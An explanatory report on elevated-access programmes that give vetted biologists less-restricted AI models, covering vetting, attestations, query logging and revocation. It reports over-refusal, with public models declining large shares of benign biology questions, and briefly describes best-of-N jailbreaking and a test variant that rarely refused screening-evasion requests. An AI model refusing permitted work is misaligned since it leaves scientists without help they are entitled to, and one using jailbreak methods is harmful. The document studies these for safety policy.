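# Logging, audit and revocation conditions for scientists with fuller access to AI models

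## What elevated access is and why conditions come with it

Elevated access is permission to use an AI model, or a setting of a model, that refuses or blocks less than the public version does. Two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, offer it to scientists who work in biology and related fields. Each runs trusted-access programmes, in which it vets organisations or people and gives elevated access, under conditions, to those who pass. The scientists and their institutions state what they want the model for. The developer may keep and review their questions, expects them to report misuse, and can take the access away.

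The conditions exist because of dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose methods or results could also be used to cause harm. Knowing which mutations help a virus spread can help a virologist plan surveillance or choose vaccine targets, but it could also help someone build a more dangerous virus. Governments regulate some of this work directly. A US policy dated 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by possible outcomes such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Reviewers who apply a test like that can ask about the laboratory, the staff and the reason for the experiment, while a chatbot usually has only a few lines of text to judge from.

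### Why a public model turns virologists away

To limit access to hazardous biological information, developers train models to refuse some requests and add safety classifiers, automated systems that scan prompts or answers and flag or block those in a risk category. Both safeguards work mainly from the words of the conversation, and a would-be attacker can type the same words as a virologist, or as a toxicologist who needs to know how fast a poison acts in order to time an antidote. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop the two scientists.

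OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem when it released GPT-5 in 2025. It said that yes-or-no refusals work poorly in biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous, and it began training its models to limit the detail of an answer instead of guessing at the user's intent. This suits a student with a general question but is less useful to a specialist, who often needs the detail that the model leaves out.

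The biosecurity group SecureBio has measured how often AI models refuse ordinary biology questions. Its BioTIER benchmark sorts 542 specialist-written prompts into three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky topics that verified researchers should be able to reach; and benign or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts until early November, when the figure jumped to 57%, still leaving roughly four in ten refused. Earlier SecureBio tests found that two older models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of its question sets on human pathology and molecular biology.

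When the classifier on Anthropic's public Fable 5 model flags a biology request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which knows less biology, so a blocked scientist may still get an answer. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August 2026 cut these diversions by roughly 85%. Some of the people affected accept the restriction. James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called it frustrating but correct that chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations make the COVID virus more transmissible, according to *Твърде опасен за хората?*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian account of a TIME article.

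SecureBio's middle tier illustrates the case for elevated access. If some biology is too risky to share with everyone but too useful to withhold from researchers, the developer has to find out who is asking.

### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's main offering is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research that it announced on 16 April 2026. It left preview on 11 September and became available worldwide to eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

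Access comes in two tiers, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the help page for applicants, sets out:

- **Rosalind Discovery** is for everyday scientific work: reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols, planning experiments. It uses the Rosalind 5.5 model with safeguards specific to the tier.
- **Rosalind Research** is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work. It includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

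Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research, which requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, even though Research has the more capable model. It probably accepts lighter monitoring of Research because it vets Research applicants more heavily at the start.

Laboratories at US universities have their own route, the Rosalind Academic Plan, which has separate eligibility rules and no access through the API (the interface that lets a customer's software call the model). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May 2026, announced another route for vetted biodefence developers and US government partners. Early users listed by Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations,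 which is working on faster vaccine development.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* applies the same idea to the company's services more generally. Selected institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

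Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetted organisations can get Claude Mythos 5.2, and life scientists apply for its advanced capabilities through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government, initially for the previous model, Mythos 5.1.

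Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform about equally on much scientific work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. These scores are averages over many tasks, so they can obscure large losses for a few users. A scientist who works entirely within the blocked area gains far more from Mythos than 0.7 percentage points.

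### What the access changes

OpenAI's newest Rosalind model allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, which the help page lists as GPT-6 Rosalind Research, on 30 October 2026 and published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) the same day. According to the news site Infobae's report on the addendum, the model has the same weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training) as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's public flagship. OpenAI added no training data and did no further tuning, but it changed what the model will answer and who may use it.

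Infobae also reported how often three models refused questions from one test of biorisk knowledge, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific:

| Model | Who can use it | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General public | 29.2% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Approved organisations | 9.4% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Approved organisations | 1.8% |

The multiple-choice questions cover the five stages of creating a biological threat and focus on practical knowledge that outsiders would struggle to find. A working scientist would ask a different mix of questions, so 29.2% does not measure the share of a virologist's everyday questions that Astra blocks. The figure is also slightly dated, because OpenAI replaced Astra as its flagship with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

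The scores on the same test suggest that the extra access unlocks knowledge the public model already has. When the most common answer from 32 attempts was scored and refusals got no credit, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%. Most of that difference comes from refusals. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra, which is about what one would expect from two models with identical weights. This arithmetic is rough, since OpenAI may not have counted refusals and majority answers in the same way.

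OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can shift, and uses this to make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A shift in the other direction would explain how GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses less with the same weights, but this is a guess. The older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses least because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company gave it extra training in life-science work and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries.

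### From blocking answers to vetting people

In that system card, OpenAI calls the trusted-access structure the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It also says that the model has no automated monitor blocking potentially unsafe answers in real time, unlike OpenAI's widely available flagship models. This describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as OpenAI deployed it in June 2026. It may not apply to Discovery, which has its own safeguards, or to GPT-Rosalind-6, which was released later.

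Some protection remains inside the model. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it kept the base model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI still runs automated classifiers as one of several signals for finding misuse, but they don't block prompts or responses.

If a classifier flags an answer for later review instead of blocking it, the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews it. Revocation (the withdrawal of access already granted) can then only prevent further answers. A reviewer who finds a dangerous exchange a week later may still stop a project that needs months of laboratory work, but cannot take back the information.

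It also means that if the model's trained refusals fail, nothing else blocks the response at the moment of use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of that model rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers made up for the early variant's weak refusals. This is not evidence that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a different model, has weak refusals, but it shows why developers like to have two layers. OpenAI gives up some of that protection by running the classifiers only after the fact.

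Without an automatic block on each answer, a developer relies more on vetting before use and checks afterwards. The checks require a query log, which records what each user sent and what the model returned, and a stated purpose to compare it with. Most conditions on elevated access provide either the log or the stated purpose.

### Insiders, borrowed accounts and false applications

An insider is someone who misuses access that was properly granted. Vetting does little against insiders, because they do work at the institution and have a real reason to ask about pathogens. OpenAI therefore requires customers to run their own insider-risk controls and to give access only to people who need it. Colleagues and supervisors may also notice things a developer cannot, such as an experiment that nobody in the group had planned.

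A stolen or shared account lets someone other than the approved user query the model. Sharing is probably more common than theft. For example, a postdoc might lend a login to a visiting student because the paperwork would take weeks. Even if the student does nothing wrong, the log attributes the student's questions to the postdoc, which undermines any later audit (a check of logs or of an institution's controls against the agreed conditions). OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials and requires strong identity checks and a process for removing people who no longer need access.

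An applicant may also have misstated the purpose from the start. OpenAI runs business verification and compliance screening on applicants outside government, which should catch a crude front company. A real laboratory that lies about its project is harder to catch. The signed statements in an application, or attestations, give a developer grounds to act only after it discovers the lie.

These cases can look identical in a log, but they differ in who can help. An institution acting in good faith can catch an insider or someone using a borrowed login, so a developer can sensibly delegate part of the job to it. If the institution itself lied, the developer can't rely on the institution's internal controls and has only its own checks.

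### One grant, from application to expiry

Suppose a vaccine company with an OpenAI Enterprise agreement wants the Research tier. An employee authorised to represent the company signs in, completes the organisational verification, describes the research and its intended use, and reviews the data-handling options and submission statements. These steps record the company's stated purpose and its first attestations.

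OpenAI then reviews whether the company has a legitimate mission and a credible use case, governs its research properly, and can control who uses the model. It also decides which tier the company qualifies for. If OpenAI approves the application, a verified owner or administrator at the company must accept the terms, acknowledge the pricing and authorise activation.

No scientist can use the model yet, because membership of the company's workspace does not by itself give access. An owner of the workspace typically creates a special role and assigns it to the approved users. Administrators below the owner can at most update an existing role. GPT-6 Rosalind Research also has a two-week preview for administrators, during which the model is off by default. OpenAI warns that a permission switched off in one role can still reach a user through another. A careless administrator could therefore give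 many people access by mistake.

The conditions on use, logging and monitoring all begin when the scientists start work. They may use the model for internal research but may not build it into a product for outsiders. According to Infobae, customers of GPT-Rosalind-6 must also have a qualified person review its results before they inform experiments, publications or important decisions. Approval does not guarantee the company zero data retention, the contract setting under which a developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default.

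Over the following months, people will leave the company, and it must remove their access. A project on influenza vaccines may shift to a different pathogen, or a new team may want to join. OpenAI tries to monitor for material changes in the approved use, the group of users and how the customer deploys the model. If something looks wrong, it can ask for information, add monitoring, require the company to fix its security, or narrow or revoke access. A developer can also suspend access, which means revoking it temporarily, while it investigates.

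Expiry is the most vaguely defined stage. OpenAI gives applicants detailed instructions for getting access but no date for expiry or renewal. Unless an applicant company's contract sets a date, access lasts until the company gives it up or OpenAI withdraws it. By then, OpenAI's initial review of the company's purpose may be years old.

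## What scientists and institutions attest to

OpenAI relies partly on customers to tell it when its first review of their purpose goes out of date. Customers promise to do so in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form that comes with a contract addendum. The form is for a programme that gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's mainline models for work in biology. OpenAI sends anyone who needs its most biologically capable models to the separate GPT-Rosalind programme.

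An applicant's answers on the form become part of its organisation's service agreement with OpenAI. This would include, for example, a laboratory manager's statement that the group studies seasonal influenza.

### What the institution promises

The addendum puts nearly every duty on the "Customer", meaning the organisation. The customer warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects", and it must tell OpenAI about material changes for as long as it uses the programme. A false or misleading answer is a material breach, which in ordinary contract law usually means one serious enough to let the other side end the contract and claim damages. It also breaches the main service agreement, so a university that gives a false answer about virology could lose whatever else it gets from OpenAI under that agreement.

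The customer must report *material* changes, but failing to report a change to *any* information on the form is also a material breach. Read literally, the clause puts a university in breach of contract if it forgets to update a contact's job title. OpenAI is unlikely to enforce the clause that way, but the customer's only protection is OpenAI's judgment.

The customer may use the programme only for legitimate, institutionally authorised research that its approved application describes. OpenAI's list of what an application may include runs from biomedical research and vaccine development through genomics and laboratory support to supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence" (roughly, the checks an investor makes before buying into a biotech company). Almost any biology that a respectable organisation does would fit this list, so the limit depends on how narrowly the applicant described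 the research. The requirement for institutional authorisation may matter more, because a scientist who pursues a private project breaks the terms even if the topic matches the application.

Under the addendum, the institution also warrants that it has misconduct policies, channels for reporting problems (such as an anonymous hotline), and "baseline" insider-risk controls. OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, so that the person who grants access does not also check how people use it. The institution must name a lead who watches for insider threats and oversees access to the programme, and it must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

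Words like "baseline" and "where appropriate" leave so much to the institution's judgment that two universities with very different controls could both sign the attestation honestly. OpenAI can check an applicant's identity and affiliation against outside records, but it can't directly observe whether anyone reviews the access list each quarter. It can ask for documents before and after approval, and applicants must be willing to supply them.

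The customer also agrees to indemnify OpenAI if anyone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms. For example, if an employee uses the access to hurt someone and the victim sues OpenAI, the employer pays OpenAI's legal fees and whatever it owes the victim. The clause seems to cover even a visiting student who borrows a login, which gives a university's lawyers a reason to ask who has the passwords. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to indemnify it, and some state universities may qualify.

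OpenAI can change any of these terms by posting a new version, and a customer accepts the changes by continuing to use the programme. An institution could therefore take on new duties without signing again.

### What the individual promises

The person who submits the form accepts the legal terms on the organisation's behalf and makes three personal declarations. They confirm that the information is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, "after due inquiry and reasonable diligence". They also confirm that they have authority to sign and have obtained the internal approvals. Finally, they promise to tell OpenAI in writing immediately if they learn that anything on the form is wrong or out of date.

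The signatory is held to a softer standard than the institution. Suppose the signatory asks the personnel office whether the institute has an anonymous reporting line, and the office wrongly says yes. If the signatory then declares that the line exists, the declaration is honest, but the institution has still given a false warranty.

The scientists who will use the model declare nothing on this form unless one of them submits it. Their duties come from their employer. The institution promises OpenAI that there is a named lead, but the lead makes no personal promise to OpenAI. If a virologist misuses the model, OpenAI can cut off the institution's access and may have a claim under the indemnity, but it is up to the institution or the police to discipline the virologist.

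### When a lab head applies

A university laboratory is often run by a principal investigator (PI), a scientist who raises its money and chooses its staff. OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan follows that structure. At a US university without an Enterprise agreement, the PI or a designated lab lead applies on behalf of the lab and then controls who in it has access, according to OpenAI. The approval does not extend to people outside the lab, even if they have an email address from the same university.

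The lab head does work that a company would give to an administrator. They sort out permissions when a member can't find the model. They also need to check which privacy terms apply before anyone adds research data, because the protections in OpenAI's Enterprise agreements do not automatically cover the Academic Plan.

One person can therefore apply for the access, hand it out and be the most likely to notice misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the separation of duties that OpenAI suggests in the addendum. The arrangement is probably good when the PI is honest, since nobody knows better what each student is supposed to be working on. But if the PI misuses the access, the people best placed to notice are students who depend on the PI for their degrees.

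Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) has a similar structure. Anthropic verifies a PI at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute, who can then add lab members, up to 25 seats in all. Anthropic may revoke the offer if the PI obtained it with inaccurate or incomplete information, and may terminate the account for misrepresentation, which includes adding ineligible people to get extra low-priced seats.

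These terms govern a discount, though, and give no elevated access. When the plan launched in August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus-class models. That probably explains why the terms include no promises like the addendum's about hotlines and insider threats.

Anthropic gives elevated biology access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 said the model was for vetted "individuals and organizations", so a scientist might be able to qualify personally. Its later page for Mythos 5.2 refers to vetted organisations, though it also invites life-science researchers to apply. Neither the announcement nor the page lists statements for applicants to sign, so OpenAI's addendum is the more detailed public example of what a developer asks an institution to attest to.

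### What an attestation can and cannot do

If a customer has signed an attestation, OpenAI need only show in a dispute that a statement in it was false, such as an institute's claim to have appointed an insider-threat lead. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to show that the customer's queries were dangerous, which in biology is often a matter of opinion. OpenAI doesn't need to prove a false statement to switch off access, because the addendum lets it suspend or terminate access at its sole discretion. Such proof matters more if OpenAI wants to end the wider agreement or recover money.

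The stated purpose also helps reviewers interpret the query log, because a question about bird influenza is hard to judge without knowing what the lab said it was doing. If the log looks odd, the institution has already named someone responsible for explaining it.

Attestation may help an honest but disorganised institution most before anyone signs, because a signatory who takes "due inquiry" seriously has to find out whether the controls exist. The signatory may discover, for example, that nobody at the institute reviews access.

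Signed attestations do not stop applicants who are willing to lie. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judged that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state with such a programme could apply through a genuine research institute, which would have little to fear from a breach-of-contract suit in an American court.

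A truthful statement of purpose can still be unhelpful, because nobody can hold a customer to a statement that is too broad to be wrong. Legitimate research can involve dangerous material. As Anthropic points out, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, they isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom. "Vaccine development" accurately describes a great deal of virology, including work on how viruses infect cells and escape immunity, so a vaccine company that gives it as its purpose has told the truth almost whatever its staff ask next.

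### One influenza project, two statements of purpose

Imagine a university group that compares published genetic sequences of seasonal influenza to help choose strains for the next vaccine. It could describe the project narrowly:

> Until June 2027, five members of our group will analyse published sequences of seasonal human influenza to support vaccine strain selection. The project involves no work with live virus.

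Or it could describe the same project broadly:

> We carry out research to support influenza vaccine development.

Both statements are true, but a reviewer who later reads the group's queries would judge them differently:

| Later query | Under the narrow statement | Under the broad statement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise papers on how well last year's vaccine matched circulating strains | In scope | In scope |
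| Compare published sequences of bird influenza | Out of scope | In scope |
| Plan laboratory work with live influenza virus | Contradicts the statement | In scope |
| Explain why some influenza strains spread more easily between mammals | Out of scope | Arguable |
| Ask about growing an unrelated virus | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Ask how to get round a DNA supplier's safety checks | Out of scope | Out of scope |

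The most useful part of the narrow statement is the last sentence, which says the group will not work with live virus. Reviewers may disagree about whether a question "supports strain selection", but if the group asks how to grow live virus, they can point to that sentence and ask for an explanation.

OpenAI may have a good reason to accept broad statements of planned work. If bird influenza breaks out on nearby farms, a group with the right skills ought to study it. If the group had described its work narrowly, the addendum would require it to tell OpenAI in writing that the work had changed, and a busy lab will often forget. Narrow statements would therefore produce many harmless breaches, and reviewers who see enough of those will stop checking them carefully. Applicants also have good reason to write broadly, since a broad statement seldom needs updating, and OpenAI's long list of approved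 uses allows it. As a reasonable compromise, applicants could name the pathogens and say whether they will handle live material, but leave the methods open.

OpenAI asks for more detail from applicants to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, who must explain who will do what, when and where. The form has six boxes for describing the project, each allowing 2,500 characters (about 400 words), and further boxes for responsible use, biosecurity and access controls. Anthropic likewise runs a biosecurity assessment on each application to its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, and can disqualify an application made in bad faith. Both programmes give something away, and scientists who want a grant expect to describe a project at length, but a drug company with forty projects and a paid contract would be much less willing to do so.

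### Matching the checks to the risk

Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed in January 2026 that developers could reserve demanding paperwork for the tools that need it. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Under their approach, which they call managed access, a developer gives users a tool on conditions that depend on the risk, instead of posting it for anyone to download.

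*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia academic, describes the framework's four risk levels. The "very low" level includes a model that predicts which proteins interact. The "high" level includes a model that its developer trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data, meaning measurements of what those genomes do. User checks range from none at the lowest level to documentation of the specific project and oversight by the user's institution at the highest.

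The checks also depend on the kind of access. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it unobserved and remove its safeguards. A developer that offers the same model through an API keeps control of it and can monitor its use, so the developer can give more people access at less risk.

Carter and Butchello wrote for specialised biological tools. A general-purpose model is hard to place on their scale because the same model may summarise a paper and help plan work with a dangerous virus. One way to address this is to sort customers by the kind of work they do, as OpenAI's Discovery and Research tiers do. The biology addendum looks uneven when compared with NTI's top level, because it requires a good deal of institutional oversight but accepts a purpose far too broad to count as project documentation.

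The framework also needs more work before developers can apply it directly. A month after its publication, Yassif wrote on NTI's website that NTI's next step was to define a clear set of risk tiers, and that it would work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. Until those tiers are defined, two developers could put the same tool at different levels and both claim to follow NTI's framework. In case studies covering national laboratories, international collaborations and small organisations, Carter and Butchello found that developers had few established resources for judging biosecurity risk.

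The Virginia academic liked the framework but doubted that university labs would adopt it. Promotion committees only recently began rewarding scientists for releasing open code and model weights, and most would give no credit for a "managed access release". Such a release also costs money to host for years. This objection is serious for academics who build biological models but applies little to OpenAI or Anthropic, which already sell access through their own servers.

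### Vetting institutions or vetting people

OpenAI mostly vets institutions. For its special access programme in the life sciences, it considers only select institutions with service agreements, and weighs their governance, biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Vetting institutions is practical because there are far fewer of them than scientists, and an institution has records to inspect, money to honour an indemnity and the power to discipline people. It will also still exist after a postdoc's two-year contract ends.

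The larger an institution is, the weaker its good reputation is as evidence about any one user. A university with a medical school has a legitimate reason to ask about almost every human pathogen. OpenAI limits the model to approved users, but the institution's administrators choose who is approved.

The alternative is to assess the scientist. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a general research plan without elevated biology access, requires applicants to be research faculty or postdocs at an eligible institution and to have published in their field within the past three years. A publication record takes years to build, so it is much harder to fake than a statement of purpose. But it is evidence of skill and only weak evidence of intentions, and a skilled insider is more dangerous than a clumsy one. The same test would exclude most graduate students, many industry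 scientists whose employers keep their work secret, and anyone without a qualifying institution. To learn about intentions, a developer would need something closer to the background checks that governments run on people who handle dangerous pathogens.

For everyday biology, vetting the institution is probably enough. At the highest tiers, there is a strong case for also checking each user, because the institution can supervise and pay, while individual checks give the developer some idea of who is using the model. An easy first step would be to have every user at those tiers sign a one-page statement that names the project and its limits. This wouldn't stop a determined liar, but someone who had signed could not easily claim later that nobody had explained what the access was for.

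## What is logged, for how long and who can read it

Reviewers compare query logs with a scientist's stated purpose. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their rules on who stores these logs and whether their own staff can read them.

### What a log entry contains

Take the university influenza group from the earlier example, and suppose one of its members asks a model to compare some published virus sequences. An entry that let a reviewer reconstruct the exchange might look like this invented one:

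| Field | Example | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User | Account of a postdoc in the group | Whom to ask about it |
| Organisation | University influenza laboratory | Finding the stated purpose |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:05 | Putting related queries in order |
| Model version | GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Which safeguards applied |
| Prompt | "Compare these with last year's vaccine strain" | What the user wanted |
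| Answer | A table of differences, with comments | What the user got |
| Files | 40 published sequences | What "these" refers to |
| Tool calls | Ran a script to line up the sequences | What the model did |
| Classifier score | 0.04 for biological risk | What to read first |

A tool call is an instruction from the model to run a program, search a database or use some other software. Reviewers could manage without a few of the logged fields, but they need the model's answer to tell whether it refused a dangerous question or answered it in full. If a safeguard turns out to be faulty, the developer can use the model version to find the conversations it needs to check.

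Prompts, answers and files are content, and most of the other logged data is metadata, meaning data about the exchange. OpenAI's "abuse monitoring logs" can contain prompts and responses, as well as metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs.

Some privacy settings remove the content of conversations but keep the metadata. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), a contract document for customers who handle patient data under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, allows OpenAI to keep the types, dates, counts and confidence scores of its safety classifications, but no part or summary of the conversation. OpenAI might learn from these that a laboratory triggered a biology classifier thirty times in March, but not whether it was asking about vaccines or weapons. An influenza group could easily trigger it that often in ordinary work, so OpenAI could use the metadata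 to identify whom to ask, but for little else.

An institution can keep its own log. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, organisations can retrieve records through the Compliance API, including an activity feed and transcripts of sessions on users' own machines. Anthropic keeps both for six years, unless the organisation sets a different period for the transcripts. The Compliance API does not capture local sessions under zero data retention.

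The developer's log covers many customers, so Anthropic could notice the same unusual request from two universities. A university sees only its own users, but it can compare their queries with laboratory notebooks and orders for materials. OpenAI relies on that local knowledge when it makes customers who opt out of normal logging responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies. The HIPAA guide also tells customers to set up their own monitoring.

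### Why agents leave longer records

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, writing code and running it, with little input from the user. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind Research in Codex (its software agent), in a tool called Work and, for separately approved customers, through the API. The model is not available in ChatGPT's ordinary Chat tab, so much of what scientists do with it will probably be agent work.

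An agent's log can include material the scientist never meant to send, whereas in a chat the scientist decides what to type. An agent asked in one sentence to find out why an experiment failed may open a folder, read eleven files, write two scripts and run each several times. The resulting log has dozens of steps and may include a colleague's notes or an unpublished draft. It is also more useful to a reviewer than a chat log, because the commands show which analysis the agent ran even if the scientist described the project vaguely.

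The log can also be incomplete. OpenAI advises scientists with large datasets to keep the raw files in their own storage and point the model to them. The developer's log would then contain the commands, the results and any extracts the model read, but not the full dataset, which would stay with the laboratory. A reviewer might see that a script ran on a file called "samples_final" but be unable to open the file.

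Agents also leave stored data that zero data retention does not cover. On Anthropic's API, the temporary computing environments in which a model runs code can hold data for up to 30 days. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date, and transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agent service stay until the customer deletes them. Customers with zero data retention can still use these features. OpenAI likewise excludes its agent and file services from zero data retention. A laboratory with zero data retention could therefore leave months of transcripts on a developer's servers without knowing it.

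### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Anthropic now calls these Covered Models, and they include Mythos 5, its public counterpart Fable 5 and their successors. The rule ended zero data retention for these models even at organisations that already had it, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

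An administrator can turn on retention in one workspace without changing the others, so a research institute could put its Mythos users in a separate workspace and keep patient records out of it.

Anthropic's main reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, adds that some attackers had used credentials stolen from business customers, which Anthropic finds hard to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

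These are good reasons to keep a log for some period. But most of the examples come from cybersecurity, where an attacker may need only hours or days, and they don't show that 30 days is right for biology, where a project can run for months.

Anthropic's automated systems assess all the data it retains, but by default none of its staff can read that data. Only a small group of approved reviewers can, and only through a controlled route. They may use this route, "for example", when an automated system has flagged something as potentially harmful, so other grounds are possible.

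Many customers disliked the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. On 19 August OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as rivals on the issue.

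Anthropic changed course two weeks later, when it released Fable 5.1. Under its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its encryption keys. Anthropic's software still analyses a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention in the meantime.

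Anthropic's pages do not support Willing's headline, which says that Anthropic is dropping the requirement for Mythos too. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated in November, offers the temporary exemption for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but does not mention any version of Mythos. According to the API documentation, zero data retention is not available for Mythos unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. A bank that uses the public model may therefore get an exemption that a virologist with elevated access does not. This is inconvenient for the virologist but makes sense as a safety measure, because Mythos blocks less biology and Anthropic has more reason to check how people use it.

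### OpenAI's retention options

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default. Its developer documentation and HIPAA guide define several alternatives that customers can apply for. One of these, called "Eyes Off" in the HIPAA guide, is now named "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing".

| Setting | Does OpenAI keep prompts and answers? | Can its staff read them? |
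|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days, sometimes longer | Yes |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Not for monitoring, though some features still store data | No, apart from rare image and file cases |
| Zero Data Retention | No, for eligible features | No, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Safety Retention | Only if a classifier flags a possible violation | Yes, if flagged |
| Private Retention, formerly Eyes Off | Yes, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |

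Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention both keep prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs. Customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring can still use features that store conversations so that an application can resume them later. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's main text services override an instruction to store conversations.

OpenAI does not promise GPT-Rosalind customers any of these alternatives, and its help page does not list the settings OpenAI will approve for each tier. A laboratory on the Rosalind Academic Plan cannot choose any of the settings in the table, because they apply to the API and the plan does not include API access.

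OpenAI can withdraw Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for a given model if it gives written notice in advance, and apply Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. It can apply Safety Retention only if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". The clause would make it easy for OpenAI to log its most capable biology model more closely than its others, though it has not said that it does so.

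Scientists who use ChatGPT instead of the API may leave a longer record. Under the HIPAA guide, OpenAI keeps a healthcare customer's ChatGPT conversations so that users can return to them. It keeps them for as long as the contract lasts, unless a user deletes them or the customer chooses a shorter period.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, the company's answer to Anthropic's rule. The process looks for patterns across related interactions, while earlier safeguards for customers with zero data retention assessed each interaction separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of queries that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack.

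When the system finds such a pattern, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert. The customer can decide whether to show OpenAI the conversation, perhaps to appeal a suspension. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer. The announcement mentions no equivalent signal to Anthropic, so Anthropic might not find out if the customer is misusing the model.

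Software can only compare this week's queries with last week's if last week's were stored, so OpenAI requires customers who combine Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing to set up storage that they control. Under this arrangement, OpenAI retains nothing, but a full record of the conversations may remain in the university's own cloud account.

### What a 30-day window shows

If a developer keeps logs for 30 days, an auditor of a 180-day project can see at most a sixth of it at once. Audits on day 90 and day 180 would together cover a third of the project. Audits every 30 days would cover all of it, but the developer would have deleted the first month's queries long before logging the last month's.

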